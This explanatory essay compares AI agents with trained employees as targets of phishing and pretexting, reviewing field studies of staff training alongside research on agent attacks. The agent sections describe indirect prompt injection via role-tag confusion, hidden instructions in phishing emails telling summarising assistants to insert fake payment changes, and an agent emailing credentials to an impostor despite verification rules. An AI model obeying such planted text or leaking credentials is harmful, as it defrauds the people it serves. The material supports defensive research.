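# Are AI agents easier to manipulate than trained employees?

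## What manipulating an employee and manipulating an AI agent involve

Social engineering means deceiving or persuading someone into giving up access, information or money, rather than breaking through technical defences. In phishing, the attacker sends a message posing as someone the recipient trusts and asks them to click a link, share a password or make a payment. In pretexting, the attacker invents an identity and a story, usually in a live exchange such as a phone call, where they can answer questions and adjust the story as they go. For decades the targets were people. AI agents are language models that use tools such as email, a browser or a terminal to carry out tasks for a user. Organisations now give these agents access to inboxes, passwords and payments too, and attackers have begun writing to them as well.

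In an ordinary payment fraud, a thief poses as a supplier that a firm has paid for years. The thief emails the firm to say that the supplier has changed banks and would like the next payment to go to the new account. The email might reach an accounts clerk at one firm and, at another, an AI agent that manages the inbox and has authority to update supplier records and schedule payments.

*Business Email Compromise*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes this fraud as a scam aimed at people and businesses that make legitimate transfers of funds. IC3 put reported losses at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud. An FBI explainer, *Business email compromise*, gives a vendor's invoice with an updated address as its first example. Nothing in such a message has to look wrong, because suppliers do change banks and an honest one could send the same email word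 for word. The recipient needs to know who wrote it and can't find that out by reading more closely. IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* therefore advises verifying any change to bank details and phoning the requester before paying.

### How the clerk goes wrong

*Many Phish in the C* (2018) traces employees' vulnerability to phishing to a routine that helps them manage a busy inbox. They trust mail from bosses, colleagues and regular contacts without deliberating, and they extend the same trust to a plausible imitation. The scams also exploit deference, since appeals to authority are a standard persuasion technique. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* summarises a psychological model of the process, in which people have limited attention and so read email out of habit. Only those who already take online threats seriously tend to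 slow down enough to notice the warning signs.

Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, used an eye tracker to study how people respond to phishing emails. They asked 115 university students and staff to play temporary office workers handling mail for a club event, and put four tailored phishing emails in the inbox without telling them. When asked later why they had fallen for a message, participants most often said they trusted the sender (94 of 226 explanations), followed by time pressure (69). But participants had looked at the sender's details for more than two seconds in only 10 of those 94 cases. People who gave their password to a fake document-sharing page had read the email for about two and a half seconds before clicking.

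When the researchers handed out paper copies and asked participants to circle anything suspicious, participants found something in all but 25 of 408 cases, so ignorance was not the main problem. Twelve times, a participant commented that the sender of a phishing email was untrustworthy and still rated the email as one to trust. The clerk with the supplier's email probably knows how to check a sender too, but nothing prompts the check because the name is familiar and the request fits the job.

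Haste is a less certain cause of falling for fraudulent emails than people's own accounts suggest, and it is an easy explanation to give afterwards. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) had 224 people judge whether emails were legitimate, and those asked to answer faster made more mistakes. But Zhuo and colleagues gave half their participants 30 emails instead of 20 for the same fifteen minutes, and this group read each message faster but did not fall for significantly more of them. The extra emails may not have been enough of a burden, as most of the measures of mental load barely differed between the groups.

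Distrust of emails about money helped protect participants in that experiment, but it would do little for the accounts clerk, who reads such emails all day. Participants were much warier of the email that asked for credit card details than of those that asked for logins, and more than ten reported distrusting any email about money.

### How the agent goes wrong

A thief can manipulate the agent in two ways. The first is agent phishing, which uses an ordinary deceptive message or page, with no hidden command, to lead an agent to take a harmful action. Here the thief sends the letter unchanged and hopes that the agent acts on it. The second is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads during a task, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. For example, the supplier's email might include an instruction, hidden from the clerk, for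 the agent to replace the account number.

Varonis, a data-security company, distinguishes injection from agent phishing in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), which describes sending four phishing scenarios to an agent the company had built. It says injection exploits the way a model turns input text into instructions, while agent phishing exploits an agent's trust in plausible requests. A firm defends against injection by working on what the software extracts from incoming data, but against agent phishing it has to establish who is asking before the agent does anything sensitive. Varonis concedes that the line between the two is not always clear, because even a polite request for a password contains an implicit instruction.

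Injection has no close counterpart in the manipulation of a clerk. Suppose the agent's user has told it to keep supplier records up to date. When the agent opens the email, the software around the model joins the developer's rules, the user's order and the text of the email into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Some of its output triggers tools, such as the one that edits a supplier's record. Labels called role tags mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool such as the mail client. Developers train models to follow instructions in the user's text and to treat the tool's text as information. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and training gives the model only a tendency to follow them.

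A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares this with an older attack on databases. There, too, attackers smuggled commands into fields meant for data. Programmers fixed the flaw at its root, because a database engine can hold a value apart from a command, so that the value never runs, whatever it contains. A language model has no such partition to enforce. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning a trusted servant whom an outsider can get to use powers the outsider lacks, and thinks that nobody may ever fully cure the problem. (OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes the same attack as a kind of social engineering.)

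Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models judge where text comes from largely by its style rather than its label. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which tag was present. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to real users' messages that they had relabelled as tool output. In all four models they tested, the messages still registered overwhelmingly as the user's. Text written in the style of a model's private reasoning also registered as the model's own reasoning, even when labelled as someone else's, whereas an employee who believes a forged letter is from the boss is unlikely to mistake it for their own thoughts.

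Ye and colleagues also tested whether the internal signal was related to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, they kept the malicious command fixed and varied only the framing around it. The agent obeyed more often when the signal identified the command more strongly as the user's. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the moderately sized models they studied (20 to 120 billion parameters), but it is still unclear whether it holds to the same degree in the largest models.

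Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons an agent might resist the hidden line, and the difference matters for testing. The agent may recognize the whole email as outside material, in which case rewording the line won't help the thief. But they think current models mostly resist because the line resembles attacks from their training, so a new phrasing may get through.

Agent phishing can work even when the agent doesn't confuse roles. The agent can correctly recognize the supplier's email as a message from outside and still change the account number, because its user told it to handle requests in the inbox. OpenAI warns against very broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review the inbox and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for malicious content to mislead the agent.

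In the first of Varonis' scenarios, an email from an outside Gmail account, signed as the team lead "Dan", requested access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox, found the credentials and sent them, even in the version where its instructions told it to verify identities first. Varonis attributes the failure to the agent having no memory of how Dan normally behaves and no unease at an odd request, which is an interpretation of a handful of trials on one set-up. Still, the agent resembles the clerk in that both knew the rule, and a plausible, urgent story kept them from applying it.

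### One email for both targets

A single phishing email can target both an employee and an AI assistant. The email-security company Barracuda published an analysis of one such campaign on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the text, and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. Those instructions could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent.

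Another of Barracuda's examples is almost exactly the bank-details case. An invoice email contained a hidden block telling the summarising assistant to add a fake priority action to change the vendor's payment details. A clerk who had seen the email and ignored it could later find the same request in the assistant's summary of the day's tasks, without the dubious sender and awkward wording. Arntz (2026) makes this point in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* and quotes the software developer Apollo Raines on why it might work: people have learned to distrust email, but "they haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant."

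Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz notes that whether a hidden instruction reaches its target depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email, so the same message may be harmless to one assistant and dangerous to another running the same model. Still, a firm whose clerk works with an assistant can no longer treat the clerk's resistance to manipulation as separate from the assistant's.

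### What counts as being fooled

Suppose the thief's email also contains a link to a fake supplier portal. The clerk or the agent might notice the fraud, click the link, disclose a password there, or complete the harmful action by changing the account number and releasing the money. Studies often report one of these four outcomes and wrongly treat it as representative of the others.

Whether an employee counts as manipulated depends on the measure used. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed simulated phishing campaigns in which a university sent harmless phishing messages to its own staff. Clicks were about four times as common as password entries, and the same person could click on a message, which counts as a failure, and then report it, which counts as a success.

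Like employees, agents can fall for one part of an attack and not another. When Varonis sent its agent a fake gift-card offer, the agent, running without security instructions, clicked the link and filled in the form with invented data instead of the real credentials. The click was still risky because it let the attacker feed further content to the agent. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found in *AgentPhishing* that some agents often failed to treat a phishing email as suspicious but complied with its request much less often than other agents did.

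The studies also define success differently. Tan and colleagues credit an agent with detection if it reports, archives or ignores the email, or unsubscribes. Hydari and colleagues give a reporting rate for university employees, so an employee who ignores a phishing email is not credited. Comparing the two figures would make an agent look more vigilant than an employee who behaved identically. Tan and colleagues also score the action an agent selects and the reply it drafts without carrying out either, so their result does not include completed payments.

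Other researchers check whether the harmful action was completed. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine simulated websites and software that inspects the final state of the site. It records separately whether the agent pressed the planted button, whether the harmful change took place, and whether the change had been reversed by the end. Strict checks of this kind can miss agents that were manipulated but failed to carry out the attack correctly. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that AgentDojo, a test that includes a simulated bank, does not count an attack as successful if the agent tries to obey the attacker but transfers the money to the wrong account.

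Test results depend as much on which attack is used as on which outcome is measured. The agent that sent credentials to "Dan" also inspected a malicious Google sign-in request, followed it to its destination and stopped before granting access. The six agents that Tan and colleagues first tested caught every phishing email from older public collections, but several then failed badly against emails the researchers had tuned to them.

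An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the target responds, and can do this many times against software with little effort. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents first with the original injections, which succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks, and then with up to 64 attempts per task, which succeeded on between 31% and 95%, depending on the agent. A simulated phishing campaign, by contrast, usually records how an employee responds to one message.

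Whether an AI agent is easier to manipulate than a clerk can be answered only once the attack, the outcome and the number of tries are specified. For example, a researcher could measure how often each changes a supplier's account number after a thief sends one email with no hidden text. The result could well reverse if the thief could hide a command in the email or write sixty times, or if the researcher counted clicks instead of changed account numbers.

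## Measuring how often trained employees fall for phishing

Most of what researchers know about employees and phishing comes from simulated phishing campaigns. The employer's security team picks a test email, often from a training company's library, and sets the mail filter to let it through. Each copy contains a link that identifies the recipient. People who click usually land on a page that explains the test and points out what they should have noticed. Security teams call this embedded training, to distinguish it from the annual security awareness course that many employers require all employees to take.

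The failure rate is the share of recipients who take the unsafe action, which in these studies is usually a click. Recipients who never open the email count as having passed. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of the test emails, but they opened only 35% in the campaigns that tracked opening. If they opened emails about as often in the other campaigns, they clicked on roughly a third of the emails they opened. That higher rate is the closer comparison for an AI agent that reads everything in the inbox.

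Absence also lowers the rate. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed 20 companies in one European group for a year and found the lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, in August, when much of the staff was on holiday. Security scanners can raise the rate, because they open links automatically and this is recorded as clicks. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, acknowledge that they could not fully remove these false clicks from their data. The rate also covers only emails that reach employees, because the security team lets its tests bypass the filter, which would block some real phishing emails.

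An employee who clicks on a phishing email also won't necessarily go on to change a supplier's bank details. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) ran a 15-month experiment with a large company. They planned to include a fake message of the kind thieves send in a chief executive's name, but the company cancelled it because it caused so much confusion among staff. The study therefore has no results for the email closest to the supplier fraud. For the other emails, the company recorded clicks and "dangerous actions", such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attachment. Staff clicked on 5.7% of the emails and took a dangerous action on 4.1%. These rates are much closer together than the rates of clicks and password entries at Hydari's university, partly because the software could detect only the dangerous action when an email had an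 attachment. Even so, the share of clicks that lead to harm clearly varies.

### How much the lure matters

The best evidence on ordinary workplace phishing comes from UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight months of test phishing emails that the health system sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received one email a month from a pool of ten. The health system randomly assigned employees to groups that received the emails in different orders and got different lessons, or none, after a click.

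A fake notice about resetting an Outlook account got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about a change to the vacation policy got 30.8%. The topic doesn't explain much of this difference, since 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling for staff benefits, which is also a human-resources matter. A security team at the same hospital in the same year could have reported a failure rate of 2% or 30%, depending on the lure (the story used to get people to click).

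The NIST Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an attempt to make such figures comparable by grading how hard a lure is to spot. Raters count the visible cues that could give an email away, such as misspellings, odd formatting or a suspicious web address. They also judge how well its premise fits the recipient's work. The two scores together give the grade:

| Visible cues | Weak fit with the recipient's work | Medium fit | Strong fit |
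|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

The supplier's email about a new bank account would count as hard, because it might contain no errors and handling such requests is the clerk's job.

Rozema and Davis tried the scale on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, each of whom received one of nineteen emails. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy lures to 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard ones. But their grades don't follow the scale very closely. The email with the most cues, 18, also had a weak premise, so the scale should rate it easy, but they list it as hard. Of the emails with 15 cues and a strong premise, they graded one medium and two hard. The results confirm that lures differ a lot, but they are weaker evidence that raters can use the scale to predict which ones will work. Rozema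 and Davis also question how long the scale will stay useful, because AI can write phishing emails without many of the flaws the scale counts.

In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested spear phishing, which is phishing written for a particular target. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and sent each of them one email. Of those who got a generic message adapted from ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts and also 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. It was 56% when people checked and edited the AI's work.

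These numbers are rough because each group had only about 25 people. The true rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The tie between AI and experts is even less certain because a formatting error affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and those drew more clicks than the rest. The participants also weren't employees at work. They had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, which gave them some reason to expect mail from strangers, so 54% is probably too high for a typical office. Signing up is less likely to explain the gap between the generic and tailored emails, because everyone had signed up on the same terms.

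For attackers, personalized phishing has mainly become cheaper. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to do the research and writing by hand, while their AI system did it for about four cents. At that price, almost any attacker can target an ordinary accounts clerk, on whom few would have spent half an hour. The study used models from 2024, and attackers now have much better ones. A firm that tests its staff with stock templates may therefore be measuring resistance to a kind of email that attackers are abandoning.

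### How many people click eventually

When employees receive a phishing email every month, the share who have clicked at least once grows over time. At San Diego, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month. Hundreds avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the last one. Lain and colleagues studied a company where 14,733 employees each received eight emails over 15 months. There, 32% clicked at least once and 25% took at least one dangerous action.

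Most clicks came from people with nothing very unusual about them, so a firm could not prevent most clicks just by training a small group of careless employees harder or moving them away from the payments system. Some employees did click repeatedly. At Lain's company, 1,448 employees clicked on two or more emails, which is 31% of those who ever clicked and about 10% of all participants, and one person fell for six of the eight. At San Diego, 3.5% clicked at least four times, more than twice what chance would produce. But if every employee at San Diego had been equally likely to click, about 64% would have clicked at least once, and the actual figure of 56% is not far below that.

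The type of job made some difference. Lain and colleagues found that staff who used a computer all day for one specialised program, such as sales clerks in the company's branches, were the most vulnerable. They did worse than both office workers and people who rarely used a computer, perhaps because their jobs required them to use email but gave them little practice with it. Gender made no difference once the researchers accounted for the type of job.

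Hydari and colleagues studied whether clicking on one test phishing email makes a person more likely to click on the next. In the raw records, people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the researchers estimate that a click followed by a lesson raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked also got the lesson, so the researchers can't tell whether the lesson did harm or merely failed to undo a habit.

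The effect was larger when the next email used the same kind of persuasion. By the higher estimate, it was about 4 points when the two emails shared no persuasive cues and 11 points when they shared all of them. This is a little discouraging for the idea that people learn from their mistakes, since a lesson about a fake deadline should help most with the next fake deadline.

### What training changes

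The San Diego trial had a proper control group, in which employees who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson. Two of the lessons were static pages and two were interactive, with questions to answer. One of each kind used the email the employee had just fallen for. On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. With so many employees, the result is unlikely to be chance, but the 1.7-point difference is much smaller than the 29-point difference in click rates between the weakest and strongest lures.

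The average benefit of training was small, and it varied by email. On a fake message about a login, about 1% of trained staff clicked, compared with 3.4% of the control group. On the vacation-policy email, which drew far more clicks, training made almost no difference: the control group clicked 31.0% of the time and the four trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%.

The 1.7-point difference may understate the value of training, for two reasons. Seeing an error page after clicking a dubious link may have made some people in the control group suspicious. All of these employees also had to take an annual security course, so the trial measured only what embedded lessons add to that. But the annual course doesn't seem to have done much either. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how long ago employees had completed it and whether they clicked. People who had finished it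 within the past month did about as well as people who were more than a year out of date. Since nobody was exempt, the course could still give a benefit that never fades, but that seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses wears off within months.

The lessons had little effect partly because few people read them. Depending on the type of lesson, people closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, and they completed only 24% of lessons overall. Among people who received an interactive lesson, those who completed it had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who didn't. This is the study's most encouraging result, but people chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful.

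Ho and colleagues give a reason to think the interactive lesson itself helped. If careful people were simply more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid phishing, employees who finished the static pages should have done better too, and they didn't. The argument is fair but not decisive, because anybody could finish a static page by scrolling to the bottom and pressing a button. Finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, so it may have selected more conscientious employees. To settle this, researchers would have to get a random selection of employees to finish the lesson and compare them with the rest.

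Lain and colleagues got a worse result. Their company sent half of the participants to a training page after a dangerous action and gave the other half no training. The trained half later clicked more often (3,593 clicks against 3,087) and took more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155). A specialist firm had helped design the page according to the usual guidelines, and reading it was optional. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. The page may have given people false reassurance, but this is only a plausible guess because just 151 employees completed the questionnaire.

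The evidence does not show that embedded training generally backfires. At San Diego, staff assigned static lessons clicked slightly less, as a group, than the control group on most of the emails. Those who had completed several static lessons were more likely to click later, but only people who keep failing can complete several, so the lessons may not be the cause. In a later experiment by Lain's team, which Ho and colleagues describe, embedded training reduced clicks a little, but no more than an email warning staff of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reminder and little from the teaching.

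Rozema and Davis tested mandatory training given before the phishing email. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, another did interactive exercises as well, and a control group had no training until the study was over. Trained staff clicked 10.5% of the time and the control group 9.8%, and neither clicks nor reports of suspicious emails differed significantly between the groups. The paper's title claims more than these results support. The firm needed nearly everyone trained for legal reasons, so the control group had only 462 people, and chance alone could move its click rate by almost three percentage points in either direction. The study rules out a large benefit, but it could not have detected one the size of San Diego's.

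Compared with the control group, training also seemed to raise clicks on easy lures and lower them on hard ones. This would matter if true, because hard lures do the most damage. But the finding relies on a comparison with perhaps 170 untrained people who received a hard lure, and no similar effect appeared with the strongest email at San Diego.

The content of the lesson may matter more than these averages suggest. In Hydari and colleagues' data, clicking on one phishing email raised the click rate the next time by only 0.1 points when the lesson page appealed to emotions or simple rules of thumb and also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked the warning signs on the phishing email did slightly worse than pages that didn't. But the data covered only 17 campaigns, and each page came with its own email, so the effect of the page's design is hard to separate from the effects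 of the rest of the campaign.

### Why other studies report larger gains

Tóth and colleagues report much better results. In the 20 companies they studied, anyone who clicked, downloaded a file or submitted information had to complete a short course before going back to normal work. The share of emails that led to one of these actions fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. The researchers saw this as an answer to Lain and colleagues, whose training was voluntary.

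The study had no untrained group for comparison. It used 31 different emails over the year, with failure rates ranging from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced a fall of this size without anybody learning anything. The study also found that 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, but the paper misreports this as the follow-up course making people 70% less likely to fail again. With an average failure rate of about 5%, someone who got five more emails would have a 77% chance of avoiding all of them by luck. At San Diego, the compulsory annual course had no visible effect, so making training compulsory probably doesn't explain the fall by itself.

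One of their results does suggest that experience helps. During hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, even though all of them had just passed an introductory security course. Later practice with test emails may have helped the longer-serving staff. They also knew what the company's genuine emails looked like, which a general course can't teach.

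Training tends to look more effective in studies that measure something other than behaviour at work. A 2024 Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, found that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but that "changes in behaviour can only be observed minimally." Similarly, in Zhuo and colleagues' office experiment, people who could find the suspicious details on paper had hardly looked at them in the inbox, where, unlike in a quiz, there is no warning that something may be wrong.

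Timing and attention account for more of the difference. In laboratory studies, volunteers have spent as long as 15 minutes on the training, while the median visit to a lesson page at San Diego lasted ten seconds or less. Laboratory researchers also often test people soon after the training. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the improvement on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after one month. An employer who trains staff once a year would need the improvement to last much longer.

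The largest claimed reductions come from companies that sell the training. *Security training cuts phishing risk by 86% globally in a year* (Harme, 2025) reports figures from KnowBe4, one of the largest vendors, covering 67.7 million test emails and 14.5 million users. According to the company, 33.1% of employees fail the test before training, and a year of training cuts that rate by 86%. KnowBe4 measures the rate before its training starts, after 90 days, and after a year or more, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Research Finds Training Produces Huge Reductions in Phishing Attack Success*.

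The millions of emails in KnowBe4's *Analyzing Training Effectiveness* don't make up for its lack of a control group. A customer can lower its click rate by choosing lures that are easier to spot, and everyone involved would like to see the rate fall. The reported rate before training, 40.5% for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, is also oddly high, since the untrained control group at Rozema and Davis' firm clicked less than 10% of the time. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course at San Diego, which may be relevant.

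Studies disagree less about how often people fail than about training, but their averages still vary widely. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, pooled 48 papers and found a mean failure rate of 21%. The San Diego emails averaged about 13%, and those at Lain's company less than 6%. The rate depends so much on the lure that none of these averages is a general human failure rate, and it is better to start a comparison between an employee and an agent from a particular email.

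### Warnings and reports from colleagues

Warnings on suspicious emails reduced clicks far more than any training did. Lain and colleagues randomly divided their participants into three equal groups. One saw the test emails without a warning, another saw a short note above each email saying that it looked suspicious, and the third saw a longer note that also listed the reasons. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group with short notes 1,427 times and the group with detailed notes 1,289 times. Both kinds of note reduced clicks by about two-thirds, and the extra detail made no significant difference. Unlike a yearly course, the note appears while the person is deciding what to do.

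These warnings would probably help less in ordinary use. The company put them only on its test emails, so they were always right, and employees could have learned to treat them as a sign of a test. A real filter would also flag honest messages, and people may come to ignore its warnings. The filter would be unlikely to detect anything suspicious in a clean email that a thief sends from a supplier's hijacked account.

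Employees can also protect one another by reporting suspicious emails. The company in Lain's study added a button for this, and over the 15 months participants reported about 9% of the test emails they received. Office workers who used computers for varied tasks reported 22%. Around a tenth of the reports came within five minutes of delivery and at least 30% within half an hour. Participants showed no sign of growing tired of reporting, and those who were thanked for a correct report later reported more. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns. Because an automatic filter sorted the reports first, the IT department had to look at only one or two a day.

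Even a low reporting rate can be enough to protect a firm. If a thief sends the same email to 100 employees, Lain and colleagues estimate that between 8 and 25 of them would report it, with one report very likely to arrive in the first five minutes. The security team can then delete the other copies. This does little for a clerk who is the only recipient, as tends to be the case in supplier fraud. The protection also depends on how quickly someone reports the email. Of the 17 emails that drew both a report and a click in Rozema and Davis's study, nine were reported first, typically by about half an hour.

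## Measuring how employees respond to pretexting

If a thief's email about a new bank account gets no reply, the thief can phone the accounts clerk instead. The clerk then has to decide while the caller waits, with no chance to reread the request or quietly ask a colleague.

### How a pretext works

The thief first gathers facts, such as who pays the invoices, when the next payment is due and whom the clerk usually deals with at the supplier. The thief then chooses an identity. According to Verizon's *How to protect your organization from a pretexting attack*, attackers pose as someone the target trusts, such as a chief executive, a bank or a supplier, and use genuine details to make the story more convincing.

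Then the thief builds trust, often by offering help. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested this by phoning their own colleagues. The caller reported a problem with the employee's computer, said it was nothing to be ashamed of, and mentioned having fixed it for other people that morning, before asking the employee to download a program. Jan-Willem Bullée, who led the experiments, explains in *Psychological manipulation*, written for the British security research centre CREST, that such a warning works as a favour, and people who receive a favour feel they owe something in return. Refusing the request then means being rude to someone helpful.

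*On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée, 2018) broke down 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers into single exchanges between attacker and target. Attackers claimed authority considerably more often than they used any other persuasion technique. This may reflect attackers' habits more than what works, because claiming authority made no measurable difference in Bullée's own experiments.

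### Why so few employers test for it

One person can send a test phishing email to thousands of employees, but a pretexting test needs someone to stay in character through every conversation. The results may depend partly on how well that person acts. One experiment at Twente used 27 people to deceive 116. When auditors tested the US tax agency in 2004, they chose to make 100 calls partly because their staff could finish that many in a day or two.

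The tester also has to lie directly to a colleague, who can't consent beforehand without spoiling the test and may feel foolish afterwards. The Twente researchers told each employee the truth at the end of the call. To limit disruption, they left out professors, secretaries, and support and laboratory staff. Unfortunately, this excluded secretaries, who probably have more in common with an accounts clerk than researchers do. Word of the test can also spread quickly. The Twente researchers asked everyone they had phoned not to talk about the call, and at the tax agency some employees contacted the security team to check on the calls while the auditors were still making them.

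Most companies don't seem to measure how their employees respond to pretexting. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual analysis of security incidents, had results from only 35 simulated campaigns that used a channel other than email. Its team "struggled to find companies" running tests by voice or text message, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement by a company that sells such tests.

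### Asking for office keys

In the Twente experiment with 27 testers, a stranger visited an employee's office, described a problem with the electronic key and offered to take it to a machine elsewhere in the building to fix it. *Physical location of smart key activators* (2018) reports that 58.6% of the 116 employees handed over their key. Employees were about as likely to do so whether the machine was close by or a longer walk away, so saving effort doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Some gave the stranger their whole set of keys, including those to their home and car, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

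Hardly anyone expects to comply with a pretexting request. Bullée describes a survey of Dutch academics in which only 3% said they would give their office key to a stranger, and none said they would install software at an unknown caller's request. An employer therefore learns very little by asking staff how they would respond.

Before the stranger's visit, the researchers gave another 46 employees a leaflet about such scams and a small reminder to keep. Of these employees, 37% handed over their key, according to Bullée's doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering*. Because the warned group was so small, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 38 percentage points. Even 5 points is more than the 1.7 points that embedded training achieved against phishing at San Diego, although Twente had far more room for improvement.

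### The fake support call

The telephone experiment gives the best evidence on how long a warning stays effective. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, four students aged 21 to 24 phoned 48 researchers in one university building on a single Monday. They told the story about the faulty computer and asked each person to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. Some of the staff had received a leaflet by email one or two weeks earlier, along with a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents.

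| Warning | Employees called | Ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| None recalled | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

In these very small groups, the warning appeared to work very well for a week and to be useless after two. Bullée and colleagues treat the one-week result as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about a 6% probability of a difference this large arising by chance. The same is true of the difference between one week and two.

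The way the researchers formed the groups may also have made the warning look more effective than it was. They chose at random which departments would get the leaflet, but afterwards they counted anyone who couldn't remember it as unwarned, and people who remember a security leaflet are probably more careful than people who don't. This can't explain why the two-week group did so badly, though, because everyone in that group remembered the leaflet too. If the warning's effect really does fade, they remembered the warning but failed to connect it with the helpful person on the phone.

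The thesis gives results for 92 people in the telephone experiment. Of those who received no warning, 40% installed the software, compared with 17% of those who received one. This is some evidence that warnings work, but weaker evidence of how long the effect lasts. Bullée and Junger (2020), in *Social engineering*, later pooled 19 studies of training against social engineering in general, covering 23,146 people, and found that it helped overall. The training that worked was relatively intensive and had a specific focus, so an emailed leaflet may be a poor test of what training can achieve.

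Bullée also sent a phishing email to 593 Twente employees, asking for personal information. A generic version fooled 19% of its recipients and a version that addressed them by name fooled 29%, compared with 40% for the phone call and 59% for the visit. This ordering fits the idea that people find it harder to refuse someone who is present, but each approach asked for something different, and an email is easier to miss than a visitor.

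### Three rounds of calls to the tax agency

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), ran a similar test three times over six years. Its callers posed as computer helpdesk staff fixing a network problem. They asked employees to give their username and change their password to one the caller suggested, which together would have let the caller log in.

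In August 2001, 71 of 100 employees complied. In December 2004, 35 of 100 did, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005). By then, staff had to acknowledge the password rules before getting access to any system and again every year, and the agency published a monthly security newsletter. After the 2004 test, the agency sent all staff an alert within two days and a longer explanation a week later, and added examples of social engineering to the compulsory annual course. But when the auditors called again in 2007, 61 of 102 people complied, according to the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2007).

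Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 35% to 60%, but timing plausibly could. The agency's Computer Security Awareness Week ended on 3 December 2004, and the auditors made their calls that month, so the 35% may reflect how employees behave just after a security reminder. This would fit the fading that Bullée and colleagues saw at Twente.

Still, the three rounds had no untrained group for comparison, and the callers may have differed in skill because a contractor helped with the first round. In 2004 the auditors picked employees by judgement instead of at random. This makes it risky to apply the results to the whole agency, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS* did when it multiplied the 2007 rate by the number of employees and concluded that almost 60,000 people were susceptible.

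The reasons employees gave in 2004 are at least as useful as the rates. Some didn't know the rules or had never heard of this kind of deception, and training could fix both. Others were having network trouble, so the story matched what they saw on their screens. Some were suspicious enough to look up the caller in the agency's address book, found no such person and changed their password anyway. A few admitted they had known they weren't supposed to share their password.

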